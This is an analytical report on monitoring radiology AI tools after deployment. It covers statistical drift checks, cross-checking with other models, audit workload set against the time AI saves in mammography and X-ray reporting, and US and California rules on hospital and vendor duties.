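*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested checks of this kind on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. The test was a simulation on old X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. "Federated" means each trust analysed its own data and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

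To check the images, the platform used another AI model to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance, then measured how far each list was from the average. At the first trust it marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. About 90% of these had a real quality problem, most often poor positioning of the patient, so the method is useful for finding bad images. But the count of 78 is a poor measure of overall image quality. The researchers set the threshold at roughly the 90th percentile of the same X-rays, so the platform would have marked a little under a tenth of them however good they were.

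The platform checked the outputs by keeping a running score for each finding, called a cumulative sum (CUSUM). A statistical model first uses the patient's age and sex to estimate the probability, p, that the tool will report the finding. To detect a doubling of the odds, the platform adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the score for a positive result and ln(1/(1 + p)), which is below zero, for a negative one. If p is 10%, a positive adds about 0.60 and a negative subtracts about 0.10. The score therefore tends to fall while 10% of scans are positive. If the odds double, so that about 18% of scans are positive, the score climbs until it crosses an alarm limit.

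One tool triggered three alarms and the other triggered one, and the remaining findings looked stable. The alarms may have been false. The researchers set each limit so that a stable tool would cross it about 5% of the time, and they did not correct for running many charts. Twenty charts on stable tools would produce one false alarm on average. The vendors had not updated either tool, but a change in the patients other than age or sex could also have caused an alarm.

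The results for images and outputs cover only the first trust, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data too late. A hospital could easily make the same mistake, and might then be unable to investigate an injury discovered months later.

### What a valid alarm would require

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in their position paper, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, that developers should treat each monitoring check as a formal hypothesis test. The people running the test would set the risk of a false alarm in advance and calculate the test's chance of detecting a real change.

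They also want separate tests for changes in data and for losses of performance, because a new scanner can change the data without making the AI less accurate. If M₀ is a tool's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest drop clinicians would tolerate, the performance test checks whether M₀ − M₁ is greater than τ. Clinicians would have to choose τ themselves, because no formula can determine how many extra missed bleeds are acceptable.

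Testing performance requires confirmed diagnoses, often many. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 86% and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. By a standard approximation, it needs about 230 confirmed bleeds. At the rate of bleeds in the Medica audit, that means about 2,700 head CTs with a reliable diagnosis, twice as many as in the audit. A small hospital might take a very long time to collect enough cases, and longer if it wanted to test performance separately in older patients or on one scanner.

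Dolin and colleagues consider this shortage of labels an unsolved problem. They suggest having experts label the most informative cases first, or using a substitute for the true diagnosis that is easier to obtain, although the substitute can itself become less reliable over time. They also reject letting a model continually retrain itself as conditions change, which would still need frequent labels and would leave no fixed version for a regulator or hospital to examine.

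Their proposal does not cover generative AI, so it offers no ready-made test for tools that draft reports. But it gives a sensible rule for reading dashboards like the one in the NHS simulation. An alarm about images or outputs is a reason to investigate, but only a comparison with reliable diagnoses can show that the tool has become less accurate.

### Running other models on the same scan

A hospital can also run several other models on each scan and check whether they agree with the commercial tool. This works without access to the tool's code and can warn the radiologist while the case is still open. Fang, Johnston and colleagues built such a system at Stanford from five models and tested it on 2,919 head CTs, 1,315 of which showed a bleed (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). The figures below are calculated from their counts for an FDA-cleared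 haemorrhage detector.

| Commercial tool's result | All five models agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged a bleed | 632 | 151 |
| Flagged a bleed that was not there | 21 | 39 |
| Correctly flagged nothing | 847 | 697 |
| Missed a bleed | 117 | 415 |

The tool made 592 errors, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of them (23%). Most of these shared errors involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. The agreement could make matters worse, because it gives a radiologist more reason to trust a wrong result.

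The tool missed about 40% of the bleeds in this test set, which contained a much higher proportion of bleeds than ordinary practice. A warning whenever at least one of the five models disagreed with the tool would have flagged 415 of the 532 missed bleeds, but also 697 scans that the tool had correctly left unflagged. Fang and colleagues therefore warned the radiologist about an unflagged scan only if all five models detected a bleed.

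Where bleeds were rare, even this strict rule worked poorly on unflagged scans. At a prevalence of 5%, close to the 6.5% in Stanford's emergency unit, rechecking the unflagged scans that triggered a warning improved accuracy by 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases got an unnecessary second look. The system did far better with flagged scans. At the same prevalence, rechecking those that triggered a warning improved accuracy by 38%, and only 0.14% of cases were rechecked unnecessarily. Both calculations assume that the radiologist is always right on the second look.

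The approach therefore seems better at weeding out false alarms than at finding missed bleeds, at least in a busy emergency department. It also takes considerable work to build. Fang and colleagues trained their models on 18,370 labelled scans, and the benefit of extra data levelled off only after about 10,000. Each new disease would need its own set of labelled scans, though language models could extract many of the labels from old reports. The monitoring models may also repeat the commercial tool's mistakes if they were trained on the same images. The researchers could not rule this out because the tool's vendor had not disclosed its training data.

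### What users do with the result

Software can also record what people do with the AI's output during their normal work, such as whether a radiologist accepts or overrides a result, how much a specialist changes an outline, or which sentences of an AI-drafted report remain in the final version. Collecting these passive signals takes users little time, but someone has to interpret them.

Corrected outlines are perhaps the easiest to interpret, because the specialist needs the outline to be right. Mayo compares them with the AI's originals using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the AI and the specialist each outline 100 pixels and share 90 of them, the coefficient is 0.9. Mayo then checks whether low values are associated with particular scanner settings. The coefficient does not measure harm, since a tiny correction near a vital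 vessel may matter more than a large one elsewhere.

Records of whether radiologists accept or override a result are harder to interpret. The new user's mistaken clicks at Mayo, for instance, looked like a rise in demand. ACR told the FDA that override records can offer insight into performance, but that fatigue, the number of alerts and overnight use affect how often radiologists override a result. Fatigue can therefore distort these records, as it does feedback clicks.

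The NHS simulation also tracked how often readers agreed with the AI over three months. At each trust, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 X-rays, split across ten sessions. Agreement stayed fairly steady at the first trust. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last. The second trust's readers were junior doctors who fitted the work around their clinical duties, while the first trust's were experienced radiographers with dedicated sessions.

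The study's abstract suggests that the junior doctors were developing automation bias, a tendency to trust the software too much. But they might equally have learned when the tool was reliable. The researchers concede that they can't tell which, because they had no independent diagnoses, and no individual reader crossed the limit for a confirmed change in behaviour.

Edits to AI-drafted reports need interpreting too. If a radiologist changes "no pleural effusion" to "small left pleural effusion", the software can record a probable error. But changing "no evidence of fracture" to "no fracture" only changes the style. A person or another language model has to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

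### When the reader and the AI make the same mistake

Automated comparison with reports still misses errors that the radiologist and the AI share, and so do passive signals. In the 14-hospital study, radiologists could see the detector's result before they wrote their reports, which Flanders and colleagues list as a limitation. The AI's result can influence a radiologist to make the same mistake, but the two can also make it independently. For example, a very faint bleed is hard for anyone to see, so both may miss it.

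If radiologists confirm every real bleed that the tool flags, comparing its results with their reports gives an apparent sensitivity of s / (s + (1 − s)d), where s is the tool's true sensitivity and d is the chance that a radiologist catches a bleed the tool has missed.

If a tool finds 850 of 1,000 patients with a bleed and radiologists catch 90% of the other 150, the reports record 135 AI misses, and the tool's apparent sensitivity is 86%. The remaining 15 bleeds go unnoticed. If the radiologists come to rely on the tool and catch only 60% of what it misses, the reports record 90 AI misses and the apparent sensitivity rises to 90%, but the number of patients with an unnoticed bleed quadruples to 60.

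A real decline in the tool could go unnoticed in the same way. If its sensitivity fell to 80% and radiologists caught only half of its misses, its apparent sensitivity would be 89%, still higher than at the start. These catch rates are invented, not estimates of how radiologists behave, but they show that the agreement rate can be high and even rise while care gets worse.

More accurate language models would not fix this, because even a model that reads a report perfectly will reproduce the report's errors. Reviewing discordant cases would not help either, because these patients are all in the concordant group. Flanders and colleagues included some concordant cases in their manual review, but the reviewers read the reports, not the images.

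Someone has to reread scans that both the AI and the radiologist called clear, preferably without seeing either opinion. If the example above had the same share of bleeds and false alarms as the Medica audit, about one in 680 of those scans would contain a missed bleed while radiologists remained alert, and about one in 170 once they relied on the tool. A reviewer who reread 100 a month would find a missed bleed roughly every seven months in the first case and every seven weeks in the second.

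A second scan or a new diagnosis could reveal some of these errors with less rereading, and ACR plans to let Assess-AI collect more clinical data from hospital records. This would mostly find errors in the reports of patients who came back to the same hospital, and it would miss errors for those who recovered without another scan.

Other models could also help choose which scans to reread. At least one of Stanford's five models disagreed with the commercial tool on 78% of the bleeds the tool missed, so a reviewer who started with the scans on which they disagreed would probably find errors faster than one who picked at random. But the reviewer would still need to include some scans on which every model agreed with the tool, because that group contained the other 117 missed bleeds.

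## How much work is left, and does it use up the time that AI saves?

The number of scans someone has to reread depends mostly on how precisely the hospital wants to measure its tool's sensitivity. Hospitals have published very little about the hours this takes, so the estimates here start from assumptions that any hospital could replace with its own figures.

### Checking the tools by hand

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a tool's sensitivity to within a margin of d on either side. A standard formula gives n, the number of patients with the condition that it needs:

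n = 1.96² × Se(1 − Se) / d²

Se is the sensitivity the hospital expects, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. If Se is 90% and d is 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients.

Nobody knows in advance which patients have the condition, so a reviewer has to go through enough scans to find them. If 5% of patients have it, the reviewer has to check 2,780 studies, which takes about 93 hours at two minutes each. A hospital that checked each of its ten tools four times a year would need about 3,700 hours a year.

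That is the work of two full-time radiologists if each spends 1,850 hours a year reading scans, which few do. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, count only 1,260 working hours in a radiologist's year (180 days of seven hours), to allow for teaching, discussions with colleagues, breaks and sick leave. At 1,260 hours each, the hospital would need almost three radiologists.

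Every input here is an assumption. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Studies to reread | Hours per check |
|---|---|---|
| None (sensitivity 90%, margin 5 points, prevalence 5%, 2 minutes per study) | 2,780 | 93 |
| Margin of 2.5 points | 11,080 | 369 |
| Margin of 10 points | 700 | 23 |
| Prevalence of 1% | 13,900 | 463 |
| Prevalence of 10% | 1,390 | 46 |
| Expected sensitivity of 80% | 4,920 | 164 |
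| 5 minutes per study | 2,780 | 232 |

The margin matters most because the formula squares it, so halving it quadruples the work. A hospital can choose a wider margin, but with a margin of 10 points, an estimated sensitivity of 90% would be consistent with a true sensitivity of 80%, which few people would accept in a tool that looks for bleeds. The hospital has no control over the prevalence of the condition, which varies a great deal between tools. Checking a tool takes five times as long when 1% of patients have the condition as when 5% do.

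Many hospitals do too few scans for a quarterly check. A hospital that does 3,000 head scans a year would need most of them for a single estimate.

### What software leaves for people to do

Software that uses a language model to compare AI results with radiology reports removes most of this rereading. If the radiologists' reports are correct, the software reads them correctly, and the tool's specificity is 95%, the tool misses 14 of the 139 patients with the condition and wrongly flags 132 of the 2,641 without it. The software lists these 146 discordant studies, which a radiologist can review in about five hours. Language models do misread reports, but misreading 2% of them would add only about two hours.

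Finding errors that both the tool and the radiologist make still requires a random audit. Suppose a reviewer rereads 200 of the 2,634 concordant studies, which takes just under seven hours, and finds no errors. If the true rate of shared errors were 1.5%, the chance of this result would be about 5%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean studies.

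Each check now takes 11 to 12 hours. Checking ten tools every quarter takes about 460 hours a year, an eighth of the manual total.

An upper limit of 1.5% still allows for a lot of harm, because about 40 patients in the 2,634 concordant studies could have a condition that both the tool and the radiologist missed. The tool found 125 patients in this batch, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 70% (125 out of 179), even though the comparison with reports showed 90%. To rule out a sensitivity below 85%, the reviewer would need to read close to 1,000 studies without finding a shared error, which would take about 33 hours. Ten tools would then take about 1,500 hours a year, and finding even one shared error would mean reading more studies.

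Most of the remaining work is therefore the random audit, which a hospital under pressure could skip without changing anything on the dashboard. These totals also leave out time spent setting up the software, testing it on labelled reports and tracing the cause of each alert.

### The price of the feedback button

Rating every AI result with a feedback button would take each radiologist about 31 hours a year, although each click is so short that the button looks like less work than an audit. This estimate assumes that a radiologist reads 100 studies a day with an AI result, works 220 days a year and takes five seconds to rate each result.

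In a department of 20 radiologists, the clicks would take about 610 hours, more than the 460 hours needed for software comparison with the smaller audit across ten tools.

In practice, radiologists would not rate every result. If they rated 14.9%, as clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute did, the time needed would fall to under five hours each, but the ratings would again depend on which cases they chose to rate.

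### What one hospital spent

One of the few figures for oversight labour comes from Stanford Health Care. Its chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, said that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months (KFF Health News, *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, January 2025). The article does not say whether either model was for radiology, and such an audit involves more work than a routine check.

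At that rate, auditing ten tools once a year would take 575 hours. This is the same order of magnitude as the estimates above, although that may be a coincidence. The 115 hours were spread over eight to ten months, which is only about three hours a week, so most of the delay must have come from something other than labour, such as waiting for data or for people to become available.

Shah also asked about AI in general, "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable?" The 20% was hypothetical. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told an agency panel that he did not believe a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm after putting it into clinical use.

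Leaving a tool unchecked has drawbacks too. KFF Health News describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, to remind doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. A routine check found that it had become 7 percentage points worse at its predictions during the covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

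### How much time AI saves on mammograms

The best evidence that AI saves time comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

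Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the group without AI (61,248 against 109,692). Radiologists also found more cancers with AI (338 against 262), and the share of women who were called back for tests but did not have cancer hardly changed.

The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to collect. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity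 was 98.5% in both groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the interval cancer results as a 12% reduction (82 cases against 93). That difference could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups (0.65 to 1.18) includes an increase of 18%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and AI-supported reading met that standard with far fewer readings.

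The trial counted readings but did not time them. In the Norwegian screening programme, a reading took 41 seconds on average, which Hovda and colleagues rounded up to a minute to avoid underestimating the work. At 41 to 60 seconds each, the 48,444 readings that Swedish radiologists avoided would have taken between 550 and 810 hours over 20 months.

Extra recalls and meetings used up some of that time. Hernström and colleagues counted 83 more recalls (women called back for further tests) in the AI group and 65 more consensus meetings, in which two radiologists discuss a difficult case. Using the Norwegian estimates of an hour of a radiologist's time per recall and about 12 minutes per consensus case, this extra work would take nearly 100 hours, leaving a saving of roughly 450 to 710 hours. Only seven of the additional recalls were false alarms, so few people would call the extra time wasted.

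Other programmes report smaller reductions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a 33.5% drop in readers' workload and a higher detection rate in Denmark.

### Why halving the readings does not halve the job

Reading screening mammograms is a small part of what breast radiologists do. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway, which together performed 247,122 screening examinations in 2024. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every examination, the reading would take 3.3 full-time posts instead of 6.5. The centres have about 71 radiologist posts in total, so reading would fall from 9% to 4.5% of the radiologists' work. This would save an average centre about 257 hours a year, or five hours a week.

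A small rise in recalls could cancel the time that AI saves. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens, and each recall takes a radiologist about an hour, compared with a minute for a reading. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a recall rate of 5.5% would add 4.6 posts, more than the AI would save. By their figures, the break-even rate is about 4.9%. In MASAI, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%, so a rise large enough to cancel the saving is more a risk of a badly adjusted threshold than an expected result. A programme still has to monitor its recall rate closely.

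These are calculations from staffing and timing data, and nobody in Norway tested an AI reader for the study. Hovda and colleagues also warn that local testing and continuing quality assurance could offset the saving, because both require radiologists, medical physicists and IT staff, who are already in short supply.

### Savings outside screening are smaller

In the rest of radiology, a single radiologist usually reads each scan, so AI can save time only by making that reading faster. One of the larger studies examined AI-drafted reports at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The group built its own model, which drafts a report for an X-ray within seconds, and the radiologist edits and signs the draft.

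In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared how long radiologists took to report X-rays before and after they had AI-drafted reports to work from, using 11,980 X-rays from each period. The average time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds per X-ray, or 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the drafts became no faster over the same period.

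Reviewers rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with AI and 16 of the earlier ones. But the drafts were not assigned at random, and radiologists who choose to use a tool may be the ones it suits.

Huang and colleagues put the total saving at just over 63 hours. Multiplying the average saving of 29.4 seconds by 11,980 X-rays would give about 98 hours, so the average presumably comes from a statistical model that does not weight every X-ray equally. The evaluation itself must have used a good part of the time saved, because rating 800 reports once, at two minutes each, takes about 27 hours, and some reports had several raters. A hospital would not repeat such a study every few months, but it gives an idea of how much work it takes to establish that a saving is safe.

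AI can save very little time on ordinary chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, six of which measured efficiency. In the most reliable study of reading time, 11 South Korean radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays. AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The average fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for normal X-rays but barely changed for those with findings (18.4 seconds without AI, 18.6 with it).

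Saving 1.5 seconds per X-ray adds up to about four hours over 10,000 X-rays. If each result required a five-second click, the clicks would take more than three times as long as the time the AI saved.

Some radiologists may take longer with AI drafts. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting using large vision-language models* timed three radiologists as they wrote reports with and without the drafts. With them, the first radiologist's time fell from 72 to 52 seconds and the second's from 143 to 127, while the third's rose from 134 to 147. Only the first radiologist's change was statistically significant, and the overall reduction of 7.8% was not.

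Results for prostate MRI vary just as widely. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* cites one study in which AI cut reporting time from 170 to 66 seconds, another in which it barely changed the time (157 to 150 seconds), and a third in which it lengthened the time from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes. The studies defined reporting time differently, so their results are hard to compare. A hospital that plans to use the time AI saves for audits should first measure whether AI saves its own radiologists time.

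### How much rereading the saved time would pay for

One way to compare the monitoring work with the time AI saves is to calculate what share of scans a hospital could reread before using up that time. If a reread takes as long as a reading without AI, the published figures are enough to work out this share.

| Use of AI | Per study without AI | Per study with AI | Share that could be reread once |
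|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms (MASAI) | 2.07 readings | 1.15 readings | 92% |
| Drafted X-ray reports (Northwestern) | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | 16% |
| Chest X-rays (South Korea) | 14.8 seconds | 13.3 seconds | 10% |

For the X-ray tools, auditing one study in 100 would use between a sixteenth and a tenth of the time saved. In a department with enough X-rays, that would provide a useful sample and leave most of the time saved. A full manual check of 2,780 studies every quarter would take more time than the tools save unless the department read at least 70,000 X-rays a year with the drafting tool, or 110,000 with the other one, and at those volumes it would use all the time saved.

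Screening appears to have far more time to spare, but it needs far more rereading because so few women have cancer. At the detection rate in MASAI's AI group, 6.4 per 1,000, finding 139 cancers takes about 21,700 mammograms. Rereading those once would use about half the time the trial saved over 20 months, after allowing for the extra recalls and meetings.

Screening programmes can use later diagnoses in a cancer registry as their reference standard, which takes little of the radiologists' time but is slow. The last women joined the MASAI trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. A programme that relied on interval cancers alone could use a failing tool for years before finding out.

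Monitoring also depends on how many patients a centre has. However diligent its staff, an average Norwegian breast centre would need about 17 months to screen enough women for 139 cancers, while all 16 centres together would need about five weeks.

### When nobody reads the scan

AI saves the most time when it removes readings altogether, but those readings also provided a reference standard without extra work. When two radiologists read a mammogram separately, each reading is a check on the other, and the programme records their disagreements without anyone having to organise an audit.

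In MASAI's AI group, only the 7.2% of examinations with the highest risk scores went to two radiologists. Almost all the others had one reader, who could see the AI's score. Hernström and colleagues explain that they wanted the score to influence readers, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This may well have improved care, but it means that the remaining reading is no longer an independent test of the AI.

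During the trial, researchers could compare the AI group with 52,872 women whose mammograms had two readers and no AI. A hospital that adopts the method for everyone has no such group.

The next step would be to remove the last human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Results like that will tempt programmes that can't find enough radiologists to let AI read alone.

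*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. The AI marked 262,055 of their examinations as normal. Radiologists read all of them anyway, and the screening found cancer in 45 of these women, about one in 5,800. This gives an idea of how many cancers would be missed if radiologists stopped reading the examinations that AI marks as normal.

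Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI marked normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard double reading, compared with 17.6% higher in the study itself. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read one of these examinations. At that speed, skipping both readings of each would save about 5,700 hours, with a small loss in detection.

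But the programme would also have stopped learning about those 45 cancers. If an update to the AI or the scanners raised the number to 90, the software would keep marking the examinations as normal, no report would contradict it, and the extra cancers would be found only when patients developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

### What sampling would have to replace

A random audit of 200 examinations would be almost useless here. If reviewers found no cancer, they could conclude only that the miss rate was probably below 1.5%, nearly 90 times the rate in the German study. On average, a reviewer would have to read about 5,800 examinations to find one cancer, which would take 63 hours.

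By a standard approximation, a reviewer would need to reread about 52,000 of the examinations marked normal, a fifth of the total, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the miss rate has doubled, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The rereading would take about 570 hours, a tenth of the 5,700 hours saved, so a programme as large as the one in the study could do this sampling and keep most of its gain.

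One site could not do this alone. The 12 sites each averaged about 22,000 examinations marked normal over the 20 months, so a single site would need about four years to accumulate 52,000. It would also have to reread every one of them, which would halve the saving.

The labour required is probably even greater. The 45 cancers were found when two radiologists read each examination, and a lone reviewer would miss some of them. Reviewers may also be less attentive when they know that the AI has marked every examination they read as normal. Mixing in some suspicious examinations without identifying them would help keep reviewers attentive, but it would add to the reading.

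Reviewers could find cancers faster by concentrating on examinations that scored just below the AI's threshold. They would then have to weight the cancers they find to correct for the uneven selection. If they reread one in five of the examinations near the threshold and one in 50 of the rest, each cancer found in the first group counts as five and each in the second as 50. They can't skip the second group, because an obvious cancer that the AI wrongly gave a very low score would appear only there.

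Hospitals would also have to keep people who can take over when the software stops working. In MASAI, a software failure left 342 examinations without an AI result, so they had standard double reading instead. That was well under 1% of the AI group, but a programme that had given up its second readers would struggle if the AI were down for a week.

Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries about hospitals using AI to justify cheaper staffing. He told CNN that much of an algorithm's performance comes from an expert reviewing its output (Eadicicco, *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t replace human workers*, 2026). A study that measured a radiologist and an AI working together provides little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

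### Who gets the time and who does the checking

AI saves everyone who reads scans a few seconds on each one, while an audit takes whole hours from one or two people. At Northwestern, at least 15 radiologists used the drafts over five months. If 15 of them had shared the 63 hours saved equally, each would have gained about four hours, in pieces of less than a minute. Those small savings can't be transferred to the colleague who has to reread 200 scans for an audit.

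Whoever decides how the saved time is used usually gets the benefit. Hernström and colleagues hope that breast radiologists will spend it on more complex work with patients, but the trial did not record how they used it. Jack Karsten, a researcher at Georgetown University, told CNN that AI is increasing both the amount of work radiologists can do and the demand for their services. If he is right, radiologists will spend the saved time reading more scans. The hospital gains capacity and patients may get their results sooner, but the radiologists are as busy as before.

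Local AI leads, IT staff and physicists do the checking, and some radiologists have done it without pay. Radiologists who are paid by the scan also lose an hour's income for each hour they spend auditing. The vendor collects its licence fee whether or not anyone at the hospital does the audit.

Hospitals can easily overlook monitoring when they decide to buy AI software. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a hospital in principle only has to integrate the software into its existing IT systems. That fairly describes installation, but monitoring takes staff time in the following years. A hospital that has already filled the saved time with new scans will have to hire someone or take the hours from patient care.

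## What do law and professional guidance ask of vendors, hospitals and radiologists?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law requires the vendor of a radiology AI tool to collect complaints, report serious harm and correct its causes. Those duties help only if someone notices that the tool has failed, and few binding rules require anyone at a hospital to check. California will require hospitals to monitor some tools for bias from January 2027, and the EU will require hospitals to do some monitoring from August 2028. The rest is mostly advice from regulators and professional bodies, which hospitals are not legally required to follow.

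### In the US, most duties start with a complaint

The FDA supervises vendors much more closely than hospitals. A vendor must run a quality system, which has had to follow the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. It must record complaints about its product, investigate them and correct the causes. It must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that the product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The deadline is five working days when the vendor has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

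Hospitals and outpatient imaging centres also have 10 working days to report any death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to. They must report deaths to both the FDA and the vendor, and serious injuries to the vendor. Reporting a malfunction that harmed nobody is voluntary. Doctors' offices are exempt from these requirements.

If a haemorrhage tool fails to flag a bleed, but a radiologist reads the scan an hour later and the patient recovers, the hospital probably doesn't have to report anything. If late treatment leaves the patient disabled, the hospital may have to report a serious injury, but staff will realise this only if someone connects the delay with the missing flag. The federal reporting rules don't require a hospital to look for such misses with an audit like Medica's.

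The rules may discourage vendors from asking for feedback. ISO 13485 defines a complaint broadly enough to include an electronic message alleging that a product performs badly, so a click on "disagree" that reaches the vendor could arguably count as one. Radiologists in the Moscow mammography programme pressed "disagree" about 1,750 times. A US vendor that treated each click as a complaint would have had to evaluate them all, which a competitor without a feedback button would have avoided.

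The FDA can order a vendor to study a device already on sale if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The FDA issues these orders for particular products, so vendors of radiology AI have no general duty to run such studies.

### What the FDA recommends

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The 67-page document covers the product's design, risks and data, and gives examples of what vendors should submit to the agency (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). A vendor that relies on performance monitoring to control a risk should describe its monitoring plan in the application.

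More than a year later the guidance was still a draft. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in 2026 that the agency was considering comments and planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive (2026). The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of an agenda, meaning it intends to publish the guidance as resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

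A final version would not bind vendors either. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard caveat that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Vendors still tend to follow guidance, because the FDA's reviewers refer to it when they assess applications. Guidance therefore has most influence over new products, and vendors of products already on sale have much less reason to write a monitoring plan.

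In August 2025 the FDA issued the current version of its final guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A PCCP is optional and sets out which changes a vendor intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new submission, but only if it follows the plan. For example, a vendor might plan to retrain its haemorrhage model every year on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the retrained model only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of scans stays above a certain level.

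A PCCP covers changes to the software. If a hospital updates its scanners and the tool starts missing bleeds, the vendor's PCCP may allow a fix, but someone first has to notice the problem and tell the vendor. Hospitals also need to track which version of the tool produced which results, because the tool can now change several times under the same clearance, and this affects comparisons between one year and the next.

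In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on monitoring. Mintz reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of sampled cases. Nobody has to do this yet, and it would require clinicians with time to review the samples.

### California will require monitoring for bias

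California's governor signed SB 503 on 30 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 503* (2026) lists it as Chapter 857 of that year's statutes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). It covers AI that helps clinicians decide on a diagnosis, a treatment or the timing of care, a description that fits most radiology tools.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), requires developers and the facilities that use their systems to make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". A biased impact is harm to a patient, including worse care or less access to care, based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Developers must try to reduce that risk. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must regularly monitor the systems they identify and take "reasonable and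 proportionate steps" against the risk.

SB 503 also entitles users to information that vendors often do not disclose. For each system with such a risk, the developer must summarise the training data, explain how it evaluated performance, and recommend how users should monitor the system. It must provide this information when it first sells the system, or earlier if the user asks, and again when it releases a material update. From 2027, Californian hospitals will often be able to demand monitoring recommendations from vendors that have not provided any.

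SB 503 has a narrow purpose, however. If a tool became equally bad for every group of patients, a hospital could miss the decline without breaking the law. The text sets no sample size, schedule or penalty. An earlier version would have made developers hire an independent auditor from 2030, according to the California Legislature's *SB 503* analysis, but the final text omits this requirement.

Checking for bias can also take more cases than checking overall accuracy. Under the earlier assumptions, a hospital needs 2,780 studies to estimate a tool's sensitivity. To estimate it as precisely for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital needs 2,780 studies from that group, so the tool would have to process about 27,800 in all. Many hospitals could comply only by accepting very rough estimates or by sharing data.

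Another new California law, AB 1979, requires health facilities and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. A radiologist who signs a report without really considering the AI's suggestion would not meet that standard, but the law provides no way to measure how often this happens.

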